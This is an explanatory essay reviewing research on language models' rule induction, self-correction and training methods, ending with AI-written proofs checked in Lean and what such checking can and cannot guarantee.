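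The models' rules also read differently from human ones. Qiu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write rules for 50 List Functions tasks and 50 MiniARC tasks, then asked others to compare them with GPT-4's. On List Functions, the two sets were about equally clear, although GPT-4's rules sometimes fitted the examples less well. On MiniARC, the human rules were much clearer and fitted the examples much better. For one puzzle, a person wrote that the object drops and any completed row disappears, as in Tetris, while GPT-4 listed conditions for changing individual cells. The raters agreed about clarity only slightly more often than chance, so their judgements of fit deserve more weight.

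When a rule failed, GPT-4 tended to patch it. In one case, its first rule was "remove the value 2", which it changed after feedback to removing 6 if there was one and otherwise removing 2. The scoring formula encourages such patches because it rewards each extra example that a rule fits and does not penalise complexity, whereas a Bayesian prior that favours simple rules would. Patching also keeps the search close to its starting point, so GPT-4 rarely recovered from a first guess that was entirely wrong.

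Choosing from more candidates can make this overfitting worse. Over three rounds on MiniSCAN, task accuracy was 95% with one candidate rule per round and 85% with five. Qiu and colleagues suspect that choosing from more rules favoured those that fitted the seen examples but did not generalise.

### Later tests of proposing rules

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested rule-finding on a much larger scale. Its puzzles change letters in a string according to the letters nearby. One rule turns "b" into "a" whenever it follows "ba", so "bab" becomes "baa". The examples always contain enough information to identify the rules, and known algorithms can find the rules efficiently. A program checks the rules the model proposes, so the model's ability to apply them doesn't affect the result.

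The six models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini. In a hard setting with four letters and three hidden rules, only o3-mini produced a set of rules that fitted all the examples. It did so for one of the ten puzzles (10%) in each of two puzzle families and three of the ten (30%) in the third.

These figures are worse than GPT-4's in the 2023 study, but the tests differ. One family in this setting requires at least 340 examples, and the models received twice the minimum, whereas a List Functions puzzle has eight. The models also had only one attempt, with no program to point out mistakes. o3-mini found between 63% and 73% of the individual rules, so it was often close. More troublingly, models did worse when Hua and colleagues supplied additional examples, which should have made the rules easier to find.

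Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to reason at length helps it infer rules from examples in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They showed eight models records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that followed some ordinary rules and some invented ones. An invented rule might let a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On the invented rules, the four reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok-3-Mini) did worse than the four non-reasoning models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2). On one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

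Jin and colleagues read the failed reasoning of three models and found that the most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as card suits. A template for the reasoning, worked examples and a limit on length raised the reasoning models' scores, and in most games they then scored higher than the ordinary models. The reasoning models therefore had the ability to find many of these rules but used it badly.

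However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ versions tested had 32 billion parameters, and Grok-3-Mini was also a small model, so size may explain part of the difference, though it can't easily explain the result for o3. GPT-4o also judged whether the rules were correct, even though it was one of the models being compared.

Some models can apply a rule better than they can formulate one. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four open models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, 100 or 200 labelled examples of a hidden rule about a few attributes. The models predicted 67 to 83% of new cases correctly. When they had to write the rule down, predictions based on it were right only 50 to 63% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. The models typically listed almost every attribute as relevant. Accuracy rose substantially when they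 were given the true rule.

Qiu and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-4, whose rules had been through several rounds of selection and correction. Training can also fix the weakness. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on similar puzzles, and the share of rules it recovered in full rose from 0% to 97%.

Prior knowledge can hide the same weakness. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) reports that models struggle to infer a language's grammar from examples when they can't recognise the language. They tend to assume its grammar follows the patterns most common among the world's languages.

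Results are much stronger where a model can write its rule as code and run it. Zhu also used ARC-AGI-2, a successor to the grid puzzles that MiniARC is modelled on. On a single run, GPT-5.5 scored 60.6% with Hourglass and 51.9% with Self-Refine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.4% and 54.4%. When the models wrote the same kind of rule but kept all the work in one conversation, they scored only 41.5% and 31.6%, so separating the work mattered more than having a written rule. With up to 32 runs per puzzle and two final answers, Gemini reached 87.8%, for about four dollars a puzzle. The puzzles are public and may have appeared in Gemini's training data, but GPT-4 had solved only 14.6% of the MiniARC puzzles, which use much smaller grids.

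## What the findings mean for relying on a model's reasoning

In tests by Qiu and colleagues and by Zhu, models often did best when a program could check their rules. Someone who asks a model for legal advice has no such program, and has to decide whether to let the model check its own answer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the model checks and how good its first answers are.

### When self-checking helps

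Let a be the share of questions that a model answers correctly at the first try. If an answer is wrong, the model catches it with probability d and then repairs it with probability r. If an answer is right, the model flags it by mistake with probability f and then spoils it with probability h. After one round of checking, accuracy is

a′ = a + (1 − a)dr − afh

so the round helps only if (1 − a)dr is greater than afh.

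A hypothetical model with a = 0.93, d = 0.06, r = 0.5, f = 0.02 and h = 0.5 gets 700 of 10,000 questions wrong. It flags 42 of those wrong answers and corrects 21. It also flags 186 of its 9,300 right answers and changes 93 of them to wrong answers. Accuracy falls from 93% to about 92.3%, even though the model is three times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one.

A perfect outside checker catches every wrong answer and never flags a right one, so d = 1 and f = 0. If the model still corrects half of the answers the checker catches, accuracy rises to 96.5%. The checker also rejects the 350 answers that remain wrong, so the user knows which ones to ignore.

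The condition can also be written as

dr / fh > a / (1 − a)

At 93% accuracy the right-hand side is about 13, so the model has to correct wrong answers at more than 13 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. The invented model's ratio is 3, which is enough only if its first-try accuracy is below 75%. The same skill at checking can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions but lower it on easy ones. This fits the flat mathematics results in Self-Refine and the small losses that Huang and colleagues found, since GPT-4 started above 90% in both.

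The chance that a model fixes a wrong answer also matters. In Self-Refine's mathematics test, that chance was at most about one in seven. At that rate, even a perfect checker would raise the hypothetical model's accuracy only to 94%.

In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that use feedback in words, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness of self-criticism to the model having the same blind spots as critic and as author. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. According to the survey, models with the same biases tend to agree when they debate, and debate doesn't consistently beat simpler single-model methods.

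Outside tools such as test programs avoid the shared blind spots, but even when a tool reports a fault accurately, the model may misread its cause, which lowers r. Tools also work only in fields where something can verify the answer.

### Dziri's interpretation

In Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (January 2025), Dziri said that on hard tasks models might be unable to reason beyond their training data, "or at least they do an approximation, and that approximation can be wrong." She said a model that solved small logic puzzles but failed on larger ones was "mimicking something that it has seen" without fully understanding it.

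In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on problems that combine many simple steps, including long multiplication and puzzles where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Quanta Magazine reports that its accuracy was 4% with two four-digit numbers.

The team then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on, including three digits by three and two digits by four. On four digits by three, it was right only 2% of the time. Dziri argues that a model that had learned the procedure could have used it on the larger numbers.

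Random errors can't explain a drop this steep. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products, and multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit number takes twelve. If a model gets 99% of the smaller problems right and makes errors at the same rate on each product, it should get nearly 99% of the larger ones right too. GPT-3 had evidently learned something that worked only for the sizes in its training data. Training it on written-out steps didn't help with larger problems either.

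GPT-3 seems to have had no general rule to apply. Later that year, Qiu and colleagues found a different failure in GPT-4, which could state a general rule but applied it unreliably.

*Faith and Fate* also gives a reason to distrust the working that a model shows. When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size outside the training data, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign of memorisation. Someone who judged the answers by the working would have rejected most of the correct ones.

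The paper adds a mathematical argument about long chains of reasoning. If a task needs n independent steps and each fails with probability ε, the chance of getting them all right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that chance is 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500.

In many tasks each step uses the result of the one before, and a later step may turn a wrong result back into a right one. If c is the highest probability of such a recovery, the chance sₙ of being right after n steps satisfies

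sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c

and in the long run it can't exceed c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate result seldom leads to the right one by luck. Accuracy then falls towards zero.

But a model that detects and corrects its mistakes as it goes doesn't depend on luck. With ε at 1% and c at 9%, the ceiling is 90%. The argument is therefore strong for a model that never rechecks its steps, but much weaker for one that corrects itself well. Reasoning models often go back over their steps, so c may be far higher for them than for the models of 2023. The paper recommends refinement methods, as well as using models for tasks that need only a few steps or can tolerate an approximate answer.

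Some of the failures were also easy to fix. Quanta Magazine describes work by Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland, whose team gave a model extra information about the position of each digit. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the extra information. Dziri said that researchers who understood how models reason could probably fix them.

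*The Generative AI Paradox*, a 2023 paper by West, Lu and colleagues, including Dziri, bears more directly on self-checking. The team compared models with people at producing text and images, then at choosing the best of several options or answering questions about what they had produced. The models could match or beat people at producing, but did worse than people on the tests of understanding. Dziri gave a talk titled "What it can create, it may not understand" at the University of Cambridge in May 2024.

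Self-Refine assumes that a model can recognise a fault more easily than it can avoid one. This result weakens that assumption but doesn't refute it, because it compares models with people. A model could be a worse critic than a person and still be good enough to improve its own drafts.

The models in both papers predate reasoning models. In September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, Dziri published a blog post titled "Have o1 Models Cracked Human Reasoning?" Her later research with colleagues studied what training models to reason can and can't add.

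### What training changes

Training can change d, r, f and h. In 2024 Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to improve on its first attempt. Simply rewarding a correct final answer doesn't work well, because the model can learn to give its best answer first and never change it. SCoRe therefore starts by rewarding good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to what the model wrote before this training. It then rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

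The team tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The table shows percentages of all the problems.

| | First attempt right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Second attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| After SCoRe | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |

In the formula, (1 − a)dr rose slightly and afh fell by more than 90%. The model mainly learned to leave its correct answers alone, and it still corrected only about one in seven of its wrong answers.

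Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexiCoder*, applied a similar idea to programming. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write a program, look for faults and rewrite it. During training, a computer ran every version against tests. The model was rewarded for each improvement and penalized for making a program worse or leaving a faulty one unchanged. After training, it had to find faults without running any code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on four sets of programming tasks.

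| Test | Before training | After training, without reflection | After training, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8 | 52.2 | 54.1 |
| CodeForces | 23.7 | 37.3 | 37.7 |

Most of the improvement on three of the four tests appeared even without reflection. Practice at correcting programs seems to have taught the model to write better ones. The reward for improving between versions was important here. When the team removed it, the LiveCodeBench score without reflection fell from 52.2% to 39.2%.

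The extra gain from reflection is harder to interpret. The two modes use different prompts, so some of the gain may come from the wording. The model also reflected exactly once on all 164 HumanEval tasks and on 1,139 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. Jiang and colleagues present this as discipline, and it does save computation, but a user can't tell from the model's decision to reflect whether the program needs it.

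SCoRe and ReflexiCoder need no outside help after training, but during training both relied on known answers or test programs to determine which revisions to reward. Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear how well their approach would work in fields where tests alone can't establish that an answer is correct.

Two 2025 studies that Dziri co-wrote examined how far reinforcement learning extends what a model can do. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen models on mathematics problems, then tested them on three kinds of new problem. The models improved notably on harder versions of the training problems. They improved much less on problems that combined skills they had learned separately, and hardly at all on problems that required a different method because the familiar one no longer worked well.

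*DELTA-Code*, by Sun, Cao and colleagues, was more encouraging. The team chose types of programming problem that a model couldn't solve even in a large number of attempts. Ordinary rewards don't help with such problems, because they are given only for complete solutions and the model never produces one. The team began by giving partial credit, for example when a program passed some of the tests. The reward for complete solutions stayed near zero for a long time, and then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. So reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, as well as making its existing skills more dependable. The new skills carried over to related problems and to combinations of them, but the model still did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

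Dziri's 2025 remark about training data therefore describes a real weakness in the models she and her colleagues studied, though training had extended those models' abilities further than the multiplication tests suggested.

### A proof that a computer can check

By late 2026, models were solving problems whose answers could not have been in their training data. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s.

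The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with w and x in the top row and y and z in the bottom row, the determinant is wz − xy and the permanent is wz + xy. For a larger table, both add up one product for every way of picking one number from each row and column. In the determinant, half of these products have a minus sign, which allows a shortcut. Researchers had long suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

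The proofs show that they were right for methods that use only addition and multiplication. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's version shows that a table with n rows needs at least about 2 to the power of k(log n)^(4/3) operations, for some positive constant k. A fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰, equals 2 to the power of 10 log n, which is smaller for large n, so no fixed power of n is enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ operations, so the number of operations required could still be much higher than either bound.

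Anthropic says an internal version of its model Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*). Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Aaronson says this kind of check gives more certainty than journals normally require of a mathematics paper.

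Both proofs end with a diagonalisation, a standard way of building an object that differs from everything on a list. Aaronson calls it "the oldest trick in the book". In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow writes that Anthropic's proof combines it with a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen, and makes essentially no use of the algebraic geometry from a long-running research programme on the problem. Combining known methods in a way that experts had missed for more than four decades goes well beyond matching patterns in old solutions. Dziri's doubt about reasoning beyond the training data no longer holds as a general claim about the strongest models.

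We can't tell from the proofs how often such a model is right. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds. With 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99%, and Lean can pick out the proof that works. Without a checker, a user would get about a thousand false proofs for every correct one. A published proof shows only that the model can solve the problem, so a user who relies on a single answer still needs to know how often the model succeeds.

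Even with Lean, people have to check that the code states the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample to the version in the code. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but it cannot detect that the author meant a different statement. For some theorems, a reader would have to go through thousands of lines of definitions to be sure that the code is right.

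This matters because people can wrongly assume that the Lean code accompanying a paper proves its main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems with accompanying code. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did.

Just over half of the papers had no Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of those because of a sign error. Three out of roughly 400 is a low rate for research mathematics, but it includes only the mistakes that someone has found.

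Experts can do the checking instead of a program. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for the classic network problem of connecting every point at the lowest total cost. Aaronson quotes them as saying that AI had generated the main ideas entirely, and that they had then verified and simplified the argument. This doesn't require Lean, but it takes the time of people who could nearly have done the work themselves.

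Many everyday uses of a model have neither kind of checker. A legal opinion or business plan contains some claims that a user can look up and some calculations that a program can repeat, but nothing comparable to Lean can confirm that the advice as a whole is sound. The user also doesn't know d or f for the question, so a model's statement that it has reviewed its answer carries little information. The user can estimate these rates by having the model check past cases with known outcomes, but the estimate holds for new cases only as far as they resemble the old ones. The results of *Faith and Fate* and *OMEGA* suggest that a model's accuracy can change sharply when the cases differ.
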